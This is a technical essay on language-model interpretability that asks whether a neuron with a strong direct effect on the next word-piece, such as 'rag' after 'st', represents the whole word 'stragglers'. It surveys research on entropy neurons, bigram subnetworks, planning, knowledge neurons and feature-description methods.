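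The division between ending a word and continuing it is also only approximate. The neuron favours starting a new word after a space, so it lowers commas, full stops and closing brackets, which also end a word but usually have no space before them.

The output weights do not show when the neuron fires. To be useful, it would have to fire mostly where a word is complete, which might include "glers" in "stragglers" and "ing" in "Trending". Its activations on those words could look like those of a word-detecting neuron, but it would also fire at the end of other words, such as "table" and "yesterday", which would distinguish the two.

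*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes token frequency neurons, another kind of neuron that affects the whole vocabulary. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the one a model would make if it knew only how often each token occurs. Such a neuron could make a rare piece like "glers" more likely just because it is rare, without any connection to "stragglers".

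### Changing confidence without favouring a token

Entropy neurons influence predictions without raising or lowering any particular set of tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, so a confident prediction has low entropy. The final-layer neuron described in the background section is an entropy neuron. It has large weights but almost the same direct effect on every logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the neuron influences predictions through the final normalization.

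Suppose the stream has length 3 and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the unembedding matrix maps the added vector to zero, the normalization now divides the stream by 5 instead of 3, so all differences between logits shrink to three fifths of their size and the ranking of the tokens stays the same. If the logit for "rag" was 3 higher than the logit for "alk", it is now 1.8 higher, and the odds between them fall from about 20:1 to about 6:1.

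For this to work, the stream must have directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, and its entropy neurons write almost entirely along them.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss twice, once letting the normalization scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but a large difference for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the change in the loss with the scale fixed was only a small fraction of the change when it could adjust.

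Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism another way by gradually replacing the normalization in GPT-2 models with division by a constant, retraining briefly after each step. Fixing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization. That version was also overconfident, although the researchers think the loss of the entropy neurons' effect is probably only part of the reason.

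Newer models also have entropy neurons, but large weights are not always a good way to find them. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that those in Llama-3-8B have relatively small output weights. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a more dependable criterion, selecting the 30 final-layer neurons whose direct logit effects varied least across tokens. Fixing these neurons at their average activations lowered the entropy of the output in all three models tested, while fixing 50 random neurons in the same way changed almost nothing. Further training seems to leave entropy neurons largely in place, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a high overlap between those in base models and those in their post-trained versions.

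Entropy neurons can also change which token a model predicts. Tighidet and colleagues gave models false statements to copy, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", followed by the start of the same sentence. Phi-1.5 normally completed this one with "English", but without its entropy neurons it wrote "Japanese". The model always chose its top-ranked token, so shrinking the differences between logits could not alone have changed the answer. Such switches were rare, but more common than when the researchers removed random neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found that increasing an entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the model more confident.

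In an example from Stolfo and colleagues, GPT-2 Small confidently predicts that "Mes" will be followed by "otherapy", making "Mesotherapy", but the text continues differently. An entropy neuron active at "Mes" reduces the model's confidence, which lowers the loss from the wrong prediction. The neuron affects whether the model completes this word, but its direct effect on the logits promotes no alternative ending and barely singles out "otherapy".

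The direct logit effect misses this because it treats the scale of the final normalization as fixed. So even in the last layer, a value near zero for every token does not show that a neuron has little influence on the next token. The same assumption distorts estimates for other parts of a model. Baroni and colleagues compared such estimates for attention heads in GPT-2 Small with the heads' actual direct effects and found that the average error was about half the size of the average effect.

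## Why a strong effect on the next token does not show that a neuron represents the word

If a neuron fires on "st" and strongly raises the logit of "rag", it is tempting to call it the "stragglers" neuron. The reasoning behind that name goes like this:

1. The neuron strongly raises the logit of "rag" after "st".
2. "rag" is the next piece of "stragglers".
3. A neuron does this only if it represents "stragglers".
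4. So the neuron represents "stragglers".

The argument is valid. Researchers can check premise 1 on the model and premise 2 on the tokenizer, but premise 3 is an assumption that people rarely state. It is a strong assumption because a neuron represents the word only if it carries information about the whole word in a form that later computation uses for more than choosing the next token.

By this definition, the neuron that Elhage and colleagues found almost certainly does not represent the word, because it is in the last layer. Only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix use its output. Attention at later positions can't use it, because the last attention block runs before the last MLP block adds to the residual stream. The neuron can affect the rest of the text only by changing which token comes next.

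A neuron a few layers earlier could have the same direct effect on "rag" and also influence other neurons, so the definition alone would not rule that neuron out. People who talk about a "stragglers" neuron may also mean only that it fires because the word is "stragglers". Premise 3 is doubtful even in these cases, because a neuron can make "rag" more likely after "st" for other reasons.

### Three other explanations

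The neuron might follow a two-token rule. It would then fire on "st" in any context and raise "rag" simply because "rag" follows "st" more often than it follows most tokens. One might expect such a neuron to have only a weak effect, since most words that begin with "st" continue differently. But suppose that "rag" makes up 1 in 100,000 tokens overall and 1 in 200 of the tokens after "st". To get from the first frequency to the second, the model has to raise the log-odds of "rag" by

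ln(0.005 / 0.995) − ln(0.00001 / 0.99999) ≈ −5.3 + 11.5 = 6.2

This multiplies the odds by about 500, but "rag" is still the wrong continuation 199 times out of 200. A large effect may therefore reflect only how often two tokens occur together.

Alternatively, the neuron might respond to a single clue, such as a context that calls for a plural noun, and contribute modestly to the prediction alongside many other neurons. In the "ing" experiment by Lad and colleagues, groups of neurons predicted the ending better than any single neuron, which is consistent with this explanation.

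The neuron might also read out a word that earlier layers have identified. Those layers would infer from the context that the word is "stragglers", and the neuron would fire when the stream contains both this information and "st". The information could come from the attention heads that Neo and colleagues studied, which recognize a context and activate a neuron for a suitable token. In this case the model does represent the word, but in the neuron's input.

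| | Two-token rule | One vote among many | Read-out | Neuron represents the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the neuron raise "rag" when it fires? | yes | yes, modestly | yes | yes |
| Does it fire on "st" in unrelated text? | yes | if its clue is present | no | no |
| What if researchers replace "stragglers" with another word in the earlier layers' state? | it still fires | it fires if its clue remains | it stops firing | it stops firing |
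| What if they switch the neuron off? | "rag" becomes less likely after every "st" | little changes | "rag" becomes less likely, but the word's state stays intact | later layers lose information about the word |

The first row is nearly the same in every column. A very large effect is some evidence against a single small vote, but otherwise the direct logit effect can't distinguish between the explanations. It depends only on the output weights, whereas the explanations differ in what makes the neuron fire and what other parts of the model do with its output. More than one explanation can also be partly right. For example, a neuron might respond mostly to "st" and a little to the context.

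### What spelling a word requires

Several words can share a continuation. A tokenizer that splits "stragglers" into st|rag|glers might split "straggly" into st|rag|gly, and both words then need "rag" after "st". One neuron could promote "rag" for both words, with the same output for each. The "number" neuron in GPT-2 Large works this way for chart positions and passport numbers.

One word also needs a different next token at each position. To write "stragglers", the model has to raise "rag" at "st" and "glers" at "rag". An ordinary neuron adds the same output vector wherever it fires, so it can't favour only "rag" at one position and only "glers" at the next. If it raised both at "st", it would also promote the nonsense word "stglers". A gated neuron could in principle do both if its output weights raised "rag" and lowered "glers", and its activation was positive at "st" and negative at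 "rag". Otherwise, spelling the word takes at least two neurons or some other mechanism. The word is the same at both positions, so a state that represents it should be useful at both, whereas the neuron that promotes "rag" is useful only at "st".

Busigin and Pinter found that a model combines the pieces of a split word mostly at the last one. Lad and colleagues describe an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token, which attends most strongly to the first. The state for a finished "stragglers" therefore forms at "glers", two tokens after the neuron fires. When the neuron fires at "st", any information about the word has to come from the context. The model may well have that information by then, but the neuron promoting "rag" does not show that it does.

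### Two-token rules in real models

Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that language models still use two-token rules, so such a rule remains a possible explanation. A bigram prediction uses only the current token and gives each possible next token the probability that it follows the current one in ordinary text. They looked for the smallest part of a trained model that could make these predictions on its own.

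They froze the model's weights and trained a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The training rewarded the masked model for matching the bigram probabilities and penalized it for every weight it kept. The mask never removed the embeddings, the unembedding matrix or the normalization weights. They then compared the masked model's surprisals, the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that came next, with those of a bigram model. In Pythia 1B, the surprisals of a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the non-embedding parameters correlated with the bigram model's at 0.959. The full Pythia 1B, which also uses context, correlated at only 0.632. Across models of different sizes, the correlation stopped improving at about 10 million parameters.

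The search can find subnetworks with fairly high correlations even in a randomly initialized model, particularly if the model has trained embeddings. Finding a good mask is therefore weak evidence about how the trained model works. Removing the subnetwork gives better evidence. Without it, the full model produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token, while removing a random set of weights with the same size and layout changed almost nothing. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to preserve as much of the model's full behaviour as possible. In Pythia 1B, the resulting subnetwork shared about 15 times as many weights with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance.

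So GPT-2 and Pythia models contain a subnetwork that maps the current token to likely next tokens, and they depend on it heavily. But the study does not show that the "rag" neuron is part of this subnetwork. More of the subnetwork's weights are in the first MLP layer than in any other, while the neuron is in the last layer of a different model. The mask also selects individual weights, not neurons.

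Single neurons can follow two-token rules too. The token detector in OPT that fires on "title" and makes "holder" more likely as the next token meets the equivalents of premises 1 and 2 for the phrase "title holder", but it fires whether the text is about a champion or a book. This refutes premise 3 as a general rule, though some neurons could still represent the words they help produce.

### If the neuron fires only for one word

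If the neuron fires on "st" only when the word will be "stragglers", its activation carries information about the word. A defender of premise 3 might say that representation requires nothing more.

A neuron can provide a lot of information about a word without identifying it. Suppose that 200 equally likely words begin with "st", and that the neuron fires for the four that continue with "rag". When it fires, the uncertainty about the word falls from log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. All 5.6 bits of information gained concern the next token. If the neuron fired only for "stragglers", it would provide all 7.6 bits.

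The neuron's output determines what the rest of the model can do with this information. Suppose one neuron fires only for "stragglers" and another only for "straggly", and both have the same output weights, which raise "rag". Someone who recorded their activations could tell the two words apart, but later layers could not do so from the neurons' outputs, because both neurons add the same vector to the stream.

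It is also hard to show that a neuron fires specifically for one word, because even the compound-word neurons that passed Gurnee and colleagues' controls fired on many unrelated phrases.

The objection has some force, because the neuron may be the first place in the network that combines information about "st" with information about stragglers in the context, just as the neuron for "Trending" combines "Trend" and "ing". If it were in a middle layer and its output differed from that of other "rag" neurons, later layers could use it to distinguish the word, and it would be a serious candidate for representing "stragglers". But the evidence for this would be its firing pattern and its influence on later layers, and a strong effect on "rag" would add little.

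### If the model has already chosen the word

If retokenization works as Elhage and colleagues suggest, a strong effect on "rag" might seem to be good evidence of representation, because the model must already represent "stragglers" for the neuron to decode it.

But this is the read-out explanation, in which the stream represents the word and the neuron reads from the stream. The neuron turns a state that could be used in many ways into a preference for one token. Elhage and colleagues also did not test whether the word was present in the stream at "st".

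There is better evidence that models choose the next piece late and separately from what they represent in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses a tool that lists the tokens an internal state makes the model more likely, on average, to write immediately or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". At the piece "ook", "orange" headed the list for many layers, with "lemon" sometimes near the top. The top token switched to "edly", the piece needed to finish the word, only in the final layers.

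This supports the idea that the last layers specialize in choosing the output token, but it doesn't show that the model represented "crookedly" at "ook". The basic version of the tool covers only concepts that have their own token, so it would probably have missed the word. And because the model was copying, it could have strongly promoted "edly" by looking back at the original sentence, without representing the word or its meaning.

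### Planned words

Experiments on planning better support the idea that models represent words before writing them. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's state at the end of the first line already contained components for "rabbit", and when researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

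The change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word, so the model had used information about "rabbit" for more than choosing a single token. The model as a whole therefore meets the definition of representing a word. A defender of premise 3 could argue that something similar happens at "st", that the model has already planned "stragglers" and the neuron is part of that plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require more than an effect on a token as proof of a plan. A representation must cause a particular word at least two tokens ahead, and it must also shape the text before that word so that the word fits. A neuron that only promotes "rag" at the token "st" fails the first condition, because "rag" is the next token. To pass, it would at least have to make "glers" more likely than it already is once "rag" has been written.

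Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They study features, which are directions in a model's internal state that a sparse autoencoder has separated out. They say a feature encodes a future token if that token is among those the feature's output direction promotes most, which is close to the evidence in premise 1. The feature counts as planning only if suppressing it early also changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next token and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the text. A feature that promotes the word but matters only just before the model writes it counts as improvisation.

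When given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features passed both tests. The features that promoted "habit" became important only at the last step. The circuit behind them combined features that responded to sounds such as "et" with features that responded to words about compulsion, such as "must" and "had to grab". These clues probably added up to "habit" without any earlier plan for it, much as many votes could add up to "rag".

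The same model did plan on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by their second element, which requires the index "1" near the end of the expression. A feature that promoted "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote "1".

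Other studies disagree about how common planning is. Hanna and Ameisen examined Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They could make the larger models end a couplet's second line on a different rhyme by changing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line. But the words in between did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models planned the rhyme without planning the line around it. Maar and colleagues, however, found signs of both kinds of planning in 23 open models, starting at 1 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's states after lines with two different rhymes and added a multiple of it at a single token. This change made Gemma 2 9B replace "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

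Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Adding the average difference between the model's states on two kinds of line changes everything that distinguishes those states, while Nainani and colleagues require specific features that promote a specific word. A model could prepare for an "-ight" rhyme without having chosen "light". *Where's the Plan? (2026)* similarly distinguishes a position where researchers can decode the coming rhyme from one where replacing the model's state changes that rhyme.

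None of this evidence concerns a single neuron. Maar and colleagues change whole vectors in the residual stream, and the other interventions act on features, each of which may involve many neurons. The Claude study found that swapping a vector for "fight" with one for "light" changed the end of a line from "coming fight" to "morning light", which also shows the effect of a direction in the stream. If "stragglers" is a planned word, we should expect to find it in this kind of direction.

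Models also may not plan much when they finish a split word. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's states before it writes share with its states at later tokens. When the task required looking ahead, the earlier states shared information with those for tokens well beyond the next one, but in settings that depended on local syntax, most of the shared information concerned the next token. The method averages over many texts, so it can't rule out a plan for "stragglers" in a particular sentence.

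### A weak effect does not rule out representation

A small direct effect on the next token does not rule out a representation of the word either. Hanna and Ameisen showed this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the largest Qwen-3 model they tested in detail continues with "an" because "accountant" is coming. They found features for "accountant" that were active at "is". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and in cases where a model had failed, multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely.

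They then repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, so that the "accountant" features could only affect the output directly. The effect became much weaker, and multiplying their activations now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the original effect had therefore passed through other features, which promote "a" or "an". Someone who looked only for a strong direct effect on "an" would have found those features and missed the ones for "accountant".

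Suppose that one neuron represents "accountant" and directly adds 0.05 to the logit of "an". Its output also gives a later neuron an activation of 1.5, and each unit of that activation adds 2 to the same logit. The first neuron therefore adds 3 through the second, but only the second looks important in a list of direct effects. The second neuron would also raise the logit of "an" for "apple" or "engineer".

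Hanna and Ameisen consider whether the model might treat "an accountant" as one word split into several tokens, in which case writing "an" would be ordinary spelling rather than planning. They reply that models behave similarly with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the upcoming number determines the verb. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a word.

A word that a model represents need not appear in its output. The Claude study asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model's middle layers contained a direction for "spider", and replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The study also checked that the "spider" direction did not simply represent the answer. In a set of similar questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer. So the model used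 its representation of "spider" to choose the token "8", which is not part of the word.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers have had a similar argument about facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" in a handful of MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely and had little effect on most other tokens. Concluding that a neuron stores the fact because it strongly affects "Ottawa" is the same kind of inference as concluding that a neuron represents "stragglers" because it strongly affects "rag".

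The way they found these neurons makes the similarity closer. Let P(v) be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation is v and everything else about the input stays the same, and let a be the neuron's actual activation. The score for the neuron is

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ = P(a) − P(0)

The integral adds up the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is how much the neuron's activation adds to the probability of the answer. Unlike the direct logit effect, the score includes effects that pass through later layers, but it still measures only an influence on one token.

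Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by applying the same method to grammar. They gave BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, sentences where it had to choose between a singular word ("this" or "that") and a plural one ("these" or "those"). The method found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, as neatly as it finds neurons for facts. When they switched off the plural neuron, plural words such as "several" became less likely, including some they had not used to find the neuron.

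But "scattered" also became less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical and "scattered" is just more common with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seemed to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the rule of grammar. Editing such neurons also had a limited effect, reversing at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. In earlier tests on facts, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

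A stronger editing method, ROME, changes the weights of an MLP layer and succeeded almost every time on the exact statement it targeted. Niu and colleagues found that the change often did not spread to equivalent statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to write that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns affect what the model writes in particular wordings.

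The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. A model might store a fact twice, once for questions about Canada and once for questions about Ottawa. Editing one copy would then leave the other intact, even though both were in MLP layers. The failed edits are good evidence that no single place holds the fact for every use, but weaker evidence that MLP layers don't store it. *MLPs are Hebbians (2026)* still describes the work on finding and editing facts as strong evidence that models store facts in MLP layers.

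The two positions are compatible if the facts are in the layers but not in individual neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope (2025)* argues that models often store more facts than they have neurons, so facts must share neurons, as phrases do. It reports that the neurons earlier methods select have a limited effect on the facts a model expresses, and that features from the residual stream after the MLP block have the greatest effect. The same may be true of "stragglers". A model can reliably represent the word, and have a neuron that reliably promotes "rag", without representing the word in that neuron.

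## How to tell which kind of neuron one has

A neuron can belong to both kinds at once. Suppose that a neuron at the second piece of st|rag|glers reads the token-identity direction for "rag" and the previous-token direction for "st". It fires only if both are present, and its output weights raise the logit of "glers". It combines two tokens in its input, as the Trend|ing neuron does, but its output is that of a prediction neuron. Strictly, it detects only the fragment "strag", but this is nearly the same as detecting the word, because few English words contain "strag" apart from "straggle" and its relatives.

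A gated neuron can do this without a carefully placed bias, because it multiplies two inputs. Suppose the gate weights read "rag" with a strength of 3 and the other input weights read "st" with a strength of 1:

| Tokens read | Gate after Swish | Other input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| st, rag | 2.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| another token, rag | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| st, another token | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Something similar probably happens in real models. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label their groups of neurons by function, and it labeled 8 percent of the groups "sub-word completion". The neurons in these groups are most common in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with a secondary peak around layers 15 to 17 of 32. Some labels may be wrong, but the first layer is far from the late layers where searches by output weights find most prediction neurons. Completing a word seems to depend partly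 on early neurons that detect its beginning.

Another group consists of eight neurons in the first two layers that detect the adverb ending "-ly". After "two independent normally", the model predicts "distributed" with near certainty. Without the eight neurons, it predicts "variables" with 99 percent probability, as if the last word were "normal". These neurons respond to what the model has just read, and they also determine the next token. How strongly a neuron responds to the text and how strongly it affects the prediction are therefore separate measurements, and a neuron can score high on both.

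### Scores for reading and predicting

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turn each measurement into a number for features from sparse autoencoders. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream. These correspond roughly to a neuron's input and output weights.

Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix gives a list L of the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. The researchers also collect T, the tokens on which the feature is most active in up to 100 sentences. The input score is the share of T that also appears in L:

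input score = |T ∩ L| / |T|

For the output score, they give the model the prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. Let p be the probability of the best-ranked token in L, r its rank, and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

After such a neutral prompt, "hair" has a probability near zero. If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the top token with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. A feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B gives almost exactly this result, and its input score is zero. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it far enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affected the next token only by changing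 how the model represented the previous word.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between scored low on both, and Arad and colleagues suggest that these play intermediate roles. Kaplan and colleagues could best decode split words from early and middle layers, so a unit that represents "stragglers" may well score low on both measures, particularly since the word has no token of its own that could appear in either list.

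The input score also has a narrower meaning than its name suggests, because it measures whether a unit promotes the same tokens it fires on. The neuron in our example fires on "rag" and promotes "glers". Its two lists have no tokens in common, so its input score is zero, although it responds to a very specific input. One has to look at T itself to find out whether a unit responds to anything specific.

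A few features have both high input scores and high output scores. One in layer 18 has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. It is active on forms of "contact", which also top the list of tokens it promotes, and "lenses" appears further down that list. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses". This is the closest case in their data to a neuron that is active on "strag" and predicts "glers". Features with high input scores generally made the model write tokens that tend to occur next to their top token.

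Arad and colleagues tested only residual-stream features in Gemma-2 models. Their formulas can be applied to neurons by replacing the decoder vector with w_out, but a gated neuron needs separate lists for positive and negative activations. Most neurons also have several unrelated functions, so T would be a mixture, and a neuron might score low even if one of its functions is clean.

### Describing what goes in and what comes out

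Researchers often have a language model describe a neuron in words, usually from the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with two kinds of description based on outputs. One uses the tokens with the largest direct logit effects. The other uses the tokens whose logits change most when the neuron or feature is amplified on 32 random prompts, so it includes effects that pass through later layers.

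They then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average than the other five. In the output test, a language model is given three sets of texts, one written while the unit was amplified and two written while other units were amplified. The description passes if the model can use it to pick the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

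This study included neurons as well as autoencoder features. For 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating passages passed the input test 86 percent of the time, and descriptions based on direct logit effects passed 71 percent of the time. An unrelated description of a neuron would pass about half the time, which makes the 71 percent less impressive. The descriptions based on logit effects did better on the output test, and the gaps across models and units reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both sources usually did best on both tests.

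Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 23 made sense only when the researchers combined the two descriptions. One of these features is active in texts about business and competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The "strag" neuron would be a similar case, because "st, rag" and "glers" are not words on their own but together spell "stragglers".

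Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron for a rare word may never fire strongly in a sample of ordinary text, so researchers may mistake it for an inactive one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 features that had seemed inactive, using the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features from the residual stream, but only 9 percent of those from MLP blocks.

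### Comparing the weights

Gerstner and Schütze developed their classification for gated neurons from the start. They compare the direction a neuron writes, w_out, with the two directions it reads, w_in and w_gate. A cosine above 0.5 counts as similar, one below −0.5 as opposite, and anything in between as roughly perpendicular. This gives six classes:

| Class | w_out compared with w_in | w_out compared with w_gate |
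|---|---|---|
| enrichment | similar | similar or opposite |
| conditional enrichment | similar | perpendicular |
| depletion | opposite | similar or opposite |
| conditional depletion | opposite | perpendicular |
| proportional change | perpendicular | similar or opposite |
| orthogonal output | perpendicular | perpendicular |

An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction already in the stream, and a depletion neuron weakens it. The conditional versions do so only if the gate also detects something else. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons fall into the first five classes, and more than 80 percent of these are conditional enrichment neurons.

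A neuron's class is a poor guide to whether it predicts tokens. Gerstner and Schütze picked one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B, and all of them strongly affect a small set of tokens. The enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the stream already favours "review". The conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the stream favours words like "nowadays" instead, perhaps because "these days" would also fit. The orthogonal-output neuron promotes "there" after "here or".

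The "strag" neuron reads "rag" and "st" and writes something different from both, so it belongs to the orthogonal-output class. A neuron that read "Trend" and "ing" and wrote a new direction for the whole word would be in the same class, although it would predict nothing, so the class does not separate the two kinds of neuron. The classification is more useful for a late neuron that both reads and writes the direction for "glers". Such a neuron amplifies a prediction that earlier layers have already made, so it is not the prediction's source.

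Perpendicular w_in and w_gate vectors do not prove that a neuron combines two tokens, because both vectors can still check for the same thing. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that reads both responds to a narrower range of inputs than a neuron that reads (1, 1) twice. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found it in several neurons.

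A second weight-based method comes from work on autoencoder features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply the encoder vector by the embedding matrix to see which tokens switch a feature on, and the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes:

tokens read = w_enc · W_Eᵀ

tokens predicted = Norm(w_dec) · W_U

Under this method, a feature counts as tied to tokens if its top tokens are spelled similarly, have similar embeddings, and stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers are tied to input tokens and almost none to predicted tokens. The input features have nearly disappeared after a third of the layers, while the prediction features grow to more than half of all features in the last layer. In Gemma-2, the shares of the two kinds change similarly across layers, because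 the model uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding and the encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned. The method can hardly be used to separate the two kinds in such a model.

Liu and Deng also checked their predictions by removing features. This changed the logit of a feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features not tied to tokens.

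They also studied attention, which bears more directly on representation. By multiplying a decoder vector by the weights of the next layer's attention heads, they could predict which features make a position attract attention from later positions. Removing these features changed the attention their position received by a median of 9 to 37 times as much as removing comparable features did. A neuron that represents "stragglers" at "glers" might likewise draw attention from later positions to the word. One can multiply a neuron's w_out by the same weights, but this covers only the next layer and shows where attention goes, not what information it moves.

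Using token lists to explain neurons is riskier. Liu and Deng note that when earlier researchers explained ordinary neurons by the tokens they predict, the explanations generally did worse than the baseline, probably because these neurons mix functions.

Avrahamy and colleagues deal with this mixing in neurons directly. Starting from a weight vector w, they search for a nearby direction v that minimizes

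−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours directions that single out a few tokens, and the second keeps v close to w. The method then masks the tokens it has found and searches again, 50 times in all. Each direction it finds is a "channel" of the neuron. Removing one channel from a neuron's gate weights almost stopped the neuron from firing on texts that matched the channel and hardly affected its response to other texts. Removing one from the output weights cut that channel's tokens by 87 to 90 percent in the model's description of the weight vector.

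One could use this method to check whether the channel that reads "rag" and the channel that writes "glers" are both substantial parts of the same neuron. But the input and output channels do not match one to one, because the neuron writes all its output channels whichever input channel made it fire.

Both weight-based methods can also find only single tokens from the vocabulary, such as "rag" and "glers", and "stragglers" is not a single token. They may miss "st" too, because the embedding matrix does not decode previous-token directions, so on the input side the "strag" neuron could look like a plain detector of "rag".

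### A test that looks past the next token

None of these measures shows whether a unit helps the model with the word as a whole. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that shows this for attention heads. The test checks whether an induction head, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, copies one token at a time or a whole word.

Take the bird name "waxwing", split as w|ax|wing. The prompt consists of some random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again followed by "w". The model can predict "ax" by copying. In a second prompt, other random tokens replace the entire first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt, insert it at the same place in the second, and measure

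concept-copying score = average of [P("ax") with the insertion − P("ax") without it]

The test works because it scores the second token after the insertion point, "ax", rather than the first, "w". Both prompts already contain the "w", so a head that only promotes "w" gets no credit. To promote "ax", the head must have passed on something about the rest of the word. A second score, for token copying, uses random tokens instead of words and measures the next token.

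In each of four models, the heads with the highest concept scores were mostly not the ones with the highest token scores. When a model copied "windowpane", split as window|p|ane, a token head attended to "window", the piece it was about to copy, and a concept head attended to "ane", where the word is complete. Copying several tokens at once doesn't seem to fully explain why some heads make later tokens more likely, because the largest effects on the second of several random tokens were at most a third as large as those on the second piece of a real name.

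Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate and switched off the top heads of each type. In Llama-2-7b, switching off concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text verbatim. Switching off token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 token heads off, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

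A further experiment showed that concept heads carry meaning rather than spelling. The researchers took the outputs of 80 such heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

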